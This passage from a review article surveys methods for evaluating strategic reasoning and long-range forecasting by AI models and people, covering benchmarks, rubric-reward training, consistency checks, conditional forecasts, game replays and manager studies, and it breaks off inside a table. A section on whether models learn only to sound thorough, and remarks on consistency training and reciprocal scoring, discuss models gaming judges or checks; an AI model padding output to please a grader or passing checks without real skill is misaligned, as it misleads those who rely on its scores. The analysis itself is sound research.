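*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is a test closer to strategy. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff must separate facts from assumptions and say what the commander still needs to know. Each of the ten scenarios is an invented crisis involving real countries, described in ten to twelve documents that are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other.

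Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing a possible plan for regime change. A good brief must point out that the two efforts need to stay separate, because mixing them would support claims that the protection is a pretext for invasion.

A model judge checks each brief against the list. Each requirement met earns 9, 5 or 2 points, each listed mistake subtracts 5 or 9, and the total is divided by the points available. A brief that earned 19 of 28 points and made one 5-point mistake would score (19 − 5)/28 = 0.5.

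The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, for a weighted score of 0.57. Across all models, briefs met 58% of requirements that a single document answered, 49% of those that needed several facts combined, and 33% of those that required a judgment found in no document. The lowest score, 31%, was for listing the information the commander still needed. More reasoning effort changed scores by at most 0.08, and not always upwards.

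Six in ten of the unmet requirements were omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. This is partly because the requirements cover what a brief should contain. The models also made three to five errors per brief from a separate list of mistakes. These were most common when the models listed known facts, where they made the listed mistake 44% of the time. One such mistake is treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which adds a hidden assumption to the plan.

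Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four trained planners check the judge on a sample. The planners agreed with one another only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and adding the judge as a fifth grader barely changed that figure. But no planners wrote briefs of their own, which would have taken a team a week or more, so we can't tell from the 62% whether the models are better or worse than a human staff.

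### Rating a forecaster's reasoning

Researchers can use forecasting tournaments to check ratings of forecasters' reasoning against what happened. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters with a ten-item checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, which includes comparing an event with similar past ones, considering other points of view and asking why a forecast might fail. In a randomised trial, the training improved accuracy by 6% to 12%.

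In the last season of a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, forecasters used the checklist to rate one another's written explanations from 1 to 5. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared the ratings of 5,190 explanations with the accuracy of the forecasts. The correlation was only 0.07 for single forecasts but rose to 0.40 when they averaged the ratings for each of 141 forecasters. Luck explains part of the difference, since a well-reasoned forecast of 10% still looks bad one time in ten.

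The raters also favored length. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, though length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. They gave little weight to extreme confidence, one of the clearest signs of a poor forecast.

Karvetski and colleagues then had GPT-4o score the explanations for 60 patterns, such as oversimplifying or reasoning from statistics. A weighted combination of these scores correlated 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.50 with the accuracy of individual forecasters. The comparison with human raters somewhat favored GPT-4o, because it saw each forecast's probability and they did not, and because the researchers had fitted the weights to outcomes from earlier seasons. In a newer study with a different rating question, people did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse on forecasters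 (0.33 against 0.46).

Both kinds of rating were better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best. A company could use them to reject weak analysis, but probably not to identify its best strategist.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used the same checklist in Bench to the Future 2. A model read the forecasters' explanations and ranked the ten items by their prominence in each one. The table shows the share of explanations in which each item ranked among the top three.

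| Item | FutureSearch's system | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 39% | 24–37% |
| Hunt for information | 38% | 84–97% |
| Adjust and update | 5% | 6–12% |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 23% | 19–27% |
| Pre-mortems and post-mortems | 38% | 4–10% |
| Select the right questions | 28% | 40–68% |
| Know the power players | 43% | 16–37% |
| Norms and protocols | 63% | 51–58% |
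| Other perspectives | 20% | 2–5% |
| Wildcards | 3% | Under 1% |

FutureSearch's system was the most accurate and emphasized pre-mortems far more than the others did. This doesn't show that pre-mortems improve forecasts, because the company had designed the format of its system's explanations, and the ranking measures prominence, not quality. FutureSearch still publishes such profiles for the third edition of the benchmark. A fairer test would add a pre-mortem to one model's instructions and change nothing else.

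Human experts also examined 130 of the worst forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning in only 24 and judged most of the others good. Many of the errors involved misjudging leaders' incentives or whether leaders would do what they said.

For example, one question from October 2025 was whether Nigerian university staff would declare a strike of at least a week before the end of the year. The model put the chance at 72%, mainly because the union's president had publicly threatened a strike. This forecast assumed that the threat was a commitment, but the president had said at the same press conference that the union would still meet to decide when to strike. FutureSearch's system identified progress in the negotiations and gave 30%, and no such strike took place.

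Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, grade reasoning by comparing it with what later proved important. Each of the benchmark's 345 past questions has a diagram of the events that led to the outcome, made after the outcome was known. In some runs, a forecaster also draws a diagram of the events it expects to matter. The forecaster's key-event recall is the share of the five most important events that appear in its diagram with similar wording and a date within seven days.

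Models that searched and drew diagrams recalled 9.8% of key events, or about half an event per question, compared with 4.9% for models that drew diagrams without searching. The diagrams did not make forecasts more accurate. Models that only searched chose the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for models that also drew a diagram. Recall was low partly because the matching was strict, since even models that could see evidence up to the day before the outcome recalled only 14.4% of key events. The grading also gives no credit for sensibly noting a danger that never materialised.

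### Rewarding good reasoning

Developers can use a rubric reward to train on a forecast without waiting for its outcome. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, published in November 2026, Chai, Liao and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 this way to research questions in stages. At the end of each stage, the model writes a belief state, a set of notes containing its current probabilities, its reasons for them, its evidence, a record of its searches and what to look for next. The software then deletes everything else, and the model continues from the notes.

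Another model grades every stage without access to the outcome. It gives up to six points each for the searches, the handling of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the notes. A stage with 5, 4, 3, 4 and 6 points earns 22 out of 30, which gives a reward of about 0.73. If the model being graded invents a fact or distorts its notes, the reward is −1 regardless of its points.

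The researchers first trained the model on examples of this way of working, then trained it further with the rubric reward, using either GRPO or the older algorithm PPO. They also tried the rubric without belief states, giving one reward for the whole forecast. The table shows Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket questions.

| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
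|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Belief states, no training | Not tested | 0.193 |
| Belief states and examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Belief states, examples and rubric (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Belief states, examples and rubric (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Rubric without belief states (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Rubric without belief states (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |

The best version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205, but not the Polymarket crowd, which scored 0.134. Most of the gain on ForecastBench came from the rubric, whereas about four-fifths of the gain on Polymarket came from the belief states and the examples, before the rubric was added. The rubric then improved the Polymarket score from 0.162 to 0.147, which could be chance. If the score differences have the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed earlier, a gain on 126 questions must exceed about 0.017 to be significant.

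Chai and colleagues argue that whether a prediction turns out right is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning behind it. They checked 150 attempts at 30 questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. But this could also mean that the errors they looked for matter little for accuracy. They did not train the same model on outcomes for comparison.

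### Whether models learn only to sound thorough

A model rewarded by a judge may learn to impress the judge. This is a serious worry because even experienced forecasters in the tournament gave higher marks to longer explanations that were no more accurate. A model trained on their ratings would probably have learned to write longer explanations.

MA-Bench shows a similar link between the length of models' briefs and their scores. The correlation was 0.70 without a length limit and 0.26 with a limit of 3,000 words. The longer briefs may have deserved their higher scores, because each requirement is for specific content and a longer brief has room for more of it. But a model trained on such a list of requirements without a length limit could score higher by naming every assumption it could think of.

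Suppose experts have identified five hidden assumptions in a plan. One model lists five assumptions, three of which match the experts'. Another lists 60 generic ones, such as "key staff will stay", and matches four. The second model wins if the grade counts only matches. If each model may submit only five assumptions, the first model wins with three matches, because five picked at random from the second model's list would match 0.33 on average.

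The belief-state experiment gives mixed evidence. On FutureX, a third set of questions about upcoming events, training with the rubric lengthened the models' reasoning from about 32,700 tokens per question to 38,000 with PPO and 41,200 with GRPO. The GRPO version got slightly more of those questions right than the PPO version, but it had worse Brier scores on ForecastBench and Polymarket. Without belief states, PPO training left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged and made the Polymarket score worse. That result is consistent with the model having learned to please the judge, though the training may simply have failed.

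However, a rubric can teach more than style, at least for short-range forecasts. The best version improved its Brier score on real events whose outcomes the judge did not know, which it could not have done just by sounding thorough. All 26 of its Polymarket forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Nobody has shown the same for hidden assumptions. Separating facts from assumptions seems to be only one of the rubric's 15 criteria, which would make it worth at most a fifteenth of the reward. Chai and colleagues did not test whether the trained model found more of the assumptions behind a plan. Machine judges also rate scenarios generously, which is another reason not to rely on their scores as evidence that it did.

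One way to test this would be to check a plan's assumptions against what later happened. As in the designs for weak signals and scenarios, the model would work from an archive that stops at a past date, here the date of a real plan. It would name five of the plan's assumptions and estimate the probability that each is false. Later events would show which ones failed, and a Brier score could grade the probabilities. Experts would rate how much damage each failure would do, so that the model could not score well by choosing trivial assumptions. The test would have to include plans that succeeded as well as plans that failed.

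This design is untested, and experts who know how a plan ended may exaggerate the importance of whatever went wrong. But some assumptions could be checked long before the plan succeeds or fails. Although Unum's scenarios run to 2040, employment figures could begin to show within a few years whether AI is replacing the workers the company insures.

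## Checks that can be made before outcomes are known

Researchers must wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast, but they can check parts of it immediately. The easiest check is whether a model's answers contradict one another.

### Logical consistency

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 35% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 40% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use a similar election example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* and note that forecasting systems often contradict themselves because they answer each question separately.

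A gambler could profit from the mistake by buying a ticket for 35 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 1%, and selling another for 40 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 5%. The gambler makes 5 cents on the two trades and keeps it whatever the result. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, the two payments cancel out. If the margin is between 1% and 5%, the gambler collects an extra $1 and owes nothing. Otherwise, neither ticket pays.

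*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed profit. It applied ten checks to models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. When o1-mini was asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, more than half of its pairs of answers were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

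The table shows how closely consistency on six of the checks tracked accuracy. Each range covers two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass.

| Check | Rule | Correlation with accuracy | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | −0.36 to 0.67 | Yes |
| Rewording | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.13 to 0.61 | Yes |
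| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.21 to 0.52 | Yes |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.54 to 0.72 | Yes |
| One condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.69 to 0.92 | No |
| Two conditions | The same rule for three events | 0.69 to 0.78 | No |

Paleka and colleagues report that some consistency checks correlated above 0.9 with accuracy, but only one of their 40 correlations was that high. The checks on conditional probabilities were the most informative, perhaps because they are hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything fails them, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations therefore don't show that making a model more consistent will make it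 more accurate.

In one experiment, researchers had a program write related questions for a small model and adjust the model's answers until nobody could profit from inconsistencies between them. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other checks, and its forecasts did not reliably improve.

The arithmetic of the Brier score helps explain why. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction in the election example is to set both forecasts to 37.5%. This always reduces the sum of the two squared errors, but the guaranteed reduction is only half the square of the gap between the original forecasts, or 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. If the candidate loses, the squared error on the 1% question even rises, from 0.35² ≈ 0.123 to 0.375² ≈ 0.141.

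### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, uses the reasoning behind forecasts as well as the probabilities. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes several related ones, such as questions about the opposite outcome, the full list of alternatives, and stricter and looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 searches the news and forecasts each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then reads all the forecasts and reasoning together and produces a new probability for each question.

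The researchers trained the smaller model on past events. They penalised it for inaccurate forecasts on the original questions, for contradictions, and for moving too far from GPT-5.1's answers. They then tested it on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench. Its Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between stricter and looser questions |
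|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model with no training for the task | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction but gained little accuracy or lost some. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question gave about 70% of the trained model's accuracy gain, so much of the benefit may come from making more attempts. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the trained model, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction seems useful mainly as a sign that one line of reasoning has missed something that another has found.

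The method covers only the three kinds of relationship used in its training, and someone must identify the related questions in advance. It would not detect that a forecast of cheap oil conflicts with a forecast of war in the Gulf.

Consistency checks are useful for long-range forecasts because they can be run before outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. After training only on short-range news questions, OpenForecaster-8B gave more consistent forecasts on long-range ones.

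But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. In 1972, a Shell manager could have put the chance of a major oil supply disruption at 1% by the end of 1973, 3% by the end of 1975 and 10% by the end of 1985. These forecasts satisfy every rule in the table, but the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. A consistency check compares forecasts only with each other, so it can't detect a mistaken assumption behind all of them. Paleka and colleagues add that a model trained only to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

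### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Planners need such forecasts to connect scenarios with decisions. A company with four scenarios and two possible plans needs eight conditional forecasts to estimate how likely each plan is to succeed in each scenario. Measuring how much harm a false assumption would do also requires two conditional forecasts.

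Conditional forecasts are slow to score, even over short periods, because a forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, only about one forecast in ten can be scored.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tests, models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander says the models seemed to partly misunderstand the task. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought models were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how models compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

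Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Alexander gives the example of a person in 2025 who wants to know whether voting for the Democrats in the 2026 US elections would harm the economy, and who asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if they win. But a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win, and might continue into 2027.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being bad in 2026. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. A bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win is then

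(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 53%.

If the Republicans win, the same calculation gives about 33%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, even though the election does not affect the economy in this example. If someone could choose the winner, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 would be 45% either way.

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y if X happens, and the second as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if somebody causes X. A planner choosing between options usually needs the second. A factory that stocks up on parts whenever its managers expect trouble may well stop production more often in months when its stocks are high, but the managers would be wrong to conclude that high stocks cause stoppages.

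A forecaster can get from the first kind to the second by asking about more circumstances. In the election example, forecasting separately for a good and a bad economy in 2026 would remove the false effect. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a model. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method works only if the forecaster includes every important circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome, and leaves out the decision's own consequences. Holding the next year's tax policy fixed, for instance, would remove from the answer any effect the election had through taxes.

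### Replaying a strategy game

Nobody can observe what would have happened if people in the past had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by using Freeciv, a free strategy game like *Civilization* in which players build cities, develop technologies, trade and fight wars. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

The institute has built and piloted a version of this test, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). Computer players play a game for 60 turns. The forecaster then reads a report on each civilization's cities, technologies, treasury and wars, and predicts the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change and let the copy continue. They have tried two changes: making a civilization a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

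When told about the change, all nine models made forecasts that were, on average, slightly closer to what happened in the changed game. But Claude Opus 4.5 did badly with the republic, with a Brier score of 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The "if" wording doesn't explain this, because the model scored 0.165 when the researchers used the same wording with no real change, close to its 0.169 on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, and the pilots don't yet include a proper human comparison. Ten people tried ordinary questions about the game, and their average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the options.

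Luck also affects each replay, so replaying a changed game once can't show the exact effect of the change. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each game many times with different random numbers and scoring the forecast against how often the event occurs. If an event's true chance is 70%, its frequency across 100 replays will usually be within nine percentage points of that.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, published a larger Freeciv test in October. It covers 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as altering a treasury, a leader's personality or how often disasters strike. For each change, the researchers also run an unchanged copy and a placebo, a copy with a change too small or irrelevant to matter. They score a model's predicted effects as

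1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the real effects),

ignoring the signs of errors and effects. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts no effect at all scores 0. If a gift of gold really leads to two extra cities and a model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

In the main version of the test, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 did best at −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. They also changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. This should worry planners who ask a model what a new policy would do, since the model may predict a large effect simply because the policy was mentioned. Some of the weakness looks correctable, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 0.13 when it had a manual of the game's rules and extra tools.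 Random variation limits even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39.

Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting effects or giving advice. Kimi K3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at forecasting undisturbed games. But when each advised another model on its plans, Sol's and Opus's advice raised that model's game score by an average of 1.40 and 1.28 points, compared with letting it review its own plan, while Kimi's advice lowered the score by 0.66. In one game, the advised model had treated a possible loss as certain, and Opus persuaded it to spend its remaining gold on a single well-defended position, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The comparison is only suggestive because it has just four advisers and 36 game worlds.

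Freeciv is also much simpler than the real world. Its computer players follow fixed rules, whereas a real competitor might change its behaviour if it learned of a company's plan. A model that fails at causal questions in the game is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones, but success in the game would be weaker evidence of how well it would help planners.

### Agreement with another panel

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, uses other people's judgment in place of the missing outcome. Forecasters earn points for predicting what another skilled panel will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, it can best predict their answer by working out the most accurate answer itself.

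In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that resolved. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that people still think questions through when their reward depends on agreement. But the forecasters had useful knowledge about these questions, and questions about the distant future may be different.

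The method can reward forecasters for repeating an error that everyone shares. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between a forecaster's answer and the other panel's median. A forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance but expects that median to be 10%. If the median is 10%, as expected, answering 60% brings a penalty of 0.25 and answering 10% brings none. A forecaster who notices something others have missed therefore scores best by hiding it, even though finding such things is much of the purpose of looking for weak signals.

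Language models make this problem worse because two copies of one model will agree with each other even when both are wrong, and models from different companies also give very similar answers. If developers trained two models only to predict each other's answers, both could settle on answering 50% to every question and receive a perfect score. Developers could reduce the risk by including questions that resolve soon and by training the reference panel on real outcomes. Neither step would help with a mistake that affects only long-range forecasts.

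Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for judgments that no outcome will ever settle. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose having top forecasters predict one another's opinions on long-range scenarios, on how informative a question is, and on how much a policy would reduce a risk. A developer could use these ratings instead of a model judge's when rewarding a scenario or a list of questions, though they would still measure only what skilled people currently think.

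### Whether short-range accuracy lasts

A planner who can't score a ten-year forecast might at least prefer forecasters who did well over the past year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on whether that works. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

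The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these 38 short-range questions and how worried they were about risks by 2100. Nobody can therefore use those results to decide which side of the argument about 2100 to believe. Short-range skill may still carry over to the long-range questions, which remain open.

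The results also gave little reason to favor particular forecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extrapolating the trend.

The evidence for language models is stronger, and it is worrying. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared about 30 models' forecasts with their general capability, measured by a combination of standard tests. Each model gave a range of values instead of a single probability. The paper's scoring method in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalises a forecast for stretching far beyond the real value.

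| Forecasts | Correlation between capability and accuracy, short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv games | +0.67 at 30 turns | −0.42 at 210 turns |
| US measles cases, 1928 to 1962 | +0.64 at 2 weeks | −0.41 at 20 weeks |

The more capable models forecast better at short range but worse at long range. They recognised accelerating growth sooner and assumed it would continue, so when it stopped, their highest estimates were far too high. The same pattern appeared with house prices before the US crash, hyperinflation and COVID-19 cases. The more capable models remained more accurate on invented data that grew in a straight line before falling, so the reversal seems to occur only when growth accelerates and then breaks.

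Naming the disease and country fixed the problem for COVID-19, but identifying hyperinflation made no difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast late-1980s Brazilian prices, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose two models forecast the number of cases in an outbreak that ends with 800. Both give a 30% chance of more than 1,000 cases, so they receive the same Brier score, even if one model's forecast ranges up to 2,000 and the other's up to a million. That difference would matter to a hospital using the forecasts to plan. In the Freeciv games, more capable models kept their advantage on yes-or-no questions at the long range where their numerical forecasts were worse. Most forecasting tournaments rely mainly on yes-or-no questions,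 so a good record in them could hide a weakness at longer horizons.

The estimate of the long-range reversal in the games is fairly imprecise (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02), and newer models may have improved. Twenty weeks is also far shorter than a decade. Still, the study gives a direct example of a ranking that reversed as the horizon grew.

The best evidence on people's forecasts over decades comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The study used subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead,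 accuracy fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

A model's short-range record may therefore be more useful when scored by subject, since its overall score is weak evidence of how well it can forecast 2036. If a model can't beat a simple rule when forecasting border disputes a year ahead, planners have no reason to trust its forecast of borders in ten years. Beating the rule would give them some reason, though the measles forecasts show that even a clear lead at short range may not last.

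### Forecasts of AI progress

AI has recently surprised good forecasters more than any other field. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The participants also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests. Across all four results, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 was also too low.

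Alexander notes that some experts see no problem here. One argument for their view is that good forecasters should sometimes be surprised. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and someone who makes 20 independent forecasts of 5% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one come true. People also remember the misses and forget the many unlikely events that didn't happen, so any list of failed forecasts will look worse than the full record.

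Related forecasts can also fail together. The four results in the 2022 tournament all depended on how fast AI improved, so a single surprise could have caused every miss. The superforecasters' probabilities imply that the chance of all four happening was about one in 32,000 if the results were independent, and as high as 2.3% if they were as closely related as possible. The true figure lies somewhere between, and even 2.3% is low enough to suggest that the superforecasters misjudged the pace of AI. This is much weaker evidence about their methods in other fields. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The errors therefore don't come from a general tendency to expect too little change.

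Other forecasts of AI have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results of several tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. The main miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. These forecasts covered only about a year, and they were for scores on existing tests, which are easier to predict than when AI will do something for the first time.

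Forecasters who only extended trends also have a respectable record over longer periods. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, is one of the few detailed long-range scenarios that readers can now check. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the scenario's technical predictions were mostly correct. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that these subjects will increasingly determine how AI affects the world, and that methods that work for technical trends either don't apply to them or give the wrong answer.

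Following the trend would have helped the superforecasters in 2022, but it made the models' forecasts of measles and hyperinflation badly wrong. Planners need to know whether a trend is likely to continue, and past data alone may not be enough to tell. For AI, the past data are also incomplete. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public data on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a measure of how long a task they could complete. Tests also change or become too easy, which makes it hard to combine old and new scores into one trend.

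The 2022 tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Planners who can't wait for the answer can choose signposts, as they would for any other assumption. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would call for revising plans that assume slow progress: AI systems completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

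## Studies of managers and foresight teams using models

Planners who use a model for strategic foresight usually ask it for ideas, edit what it writes and make the decisions themselves. A model that forecasts well on its own may therefore add little if they ignore its good suggestions or accept its bad ones.

Some researchers have run controlled experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without a model. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause. But the tasks are short, and little depends on them. Case reports describe real organisations with real budgets, but nobody can know what the staff would have decided without the model. Surveys record how practitioners use models and how useful they find them, though people can be pleased with a tool that doesn't help them.

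### Choosing a startup with a chatbot

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026), 348 people watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter projects and chose the one they expected to be more successful. All had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. One project, a water filter bottle called Vitaloop, had met its funding goal, delivered on time and gone on sale elsewhere. The other, a charging and storage product for power sockets called Tidee, had done none of these.

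Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without a time limit, and with or without a chatbot. Those with a limit had three minutes per project, including the video, and 20 seconds to choose. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to use only information from the videos.

Everyone listed the pros and cons of each project. The researchers sorted these points into ten categories, such as market size, costs and funding, and counted how many categories each person covered across the two projects, out of a possible 20.

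| Time limit | Chatbot | Categories covered | Chose the successful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4.10 | 62% |
| No | Yes | 9.42 | 66% |
| Yes | No | 3.23 | 54% |
| Yes | Yes | 4.15 | 65% |

The chatbot changed how people described the projects. When there was no time limit, its users covered more than twice as many categories, and the share of their points about matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs or competitors, rose from 17% to 42%. They made fewer points in each category. Their lists also differed more from the group's average, though that measure was strongly correlated with the number of categories covered (−0.80).

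Averaged over the two time conditions, the chatbot's users were right about 7 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval roughly −3 to 17). The experiment was too small to rule out that the chatbot helped. On a second measure, based on how likely people thought each project was to succeed, there was almost no difference.

The experiment's main weakness is that all 348 participants judged the same two projects, so it tests foresight against only one outcome. Adding more participants would not fix this. If GPT-4o happened to rate bottles above plugs for a bad reason, its users would still have appeared to have good judgment, though they might have done badly with another pair. The researchers found three suitable pairs among 58 videos, then dropped two of them.

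However, chatbot users reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Participants with both a time limit and a chatbot felt the most rushed. Kanis and colleagues warn managers against copying a model's points without understanding why they matter. If participants did that, the 9.42 categories partly reflect the chatbot's analysis of the projects rather than their own.

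### Checking a model's work or accepting it

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested whether the design of an AI tool matters. In December 2024, they asked 976 managers to devise a profitable startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager first wrote a plan alone and estimated its chance of success. They then revised the plan without help, with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, or with Aristotle, a tool made of three GPT-4o assistants.

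Aristotle has three assistants. One reads each message and passes it either to a second, which drafts a theory of how the business would create value, or to a third, which explains and coaches. Both tools in the study appeared on screen as Aristotle, so managers couldn't tell which one they had. Two experts who didn't know what each manager had used rated every plan from 1 to 5 before and after the revision.

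The table shows how much more each group's estimates and ratings rose than those of similar managers without AI. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Managers | Tool | Own estimate of success, in percentage points | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | Ordinary chatbot | +1.7 | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | −0.03 |
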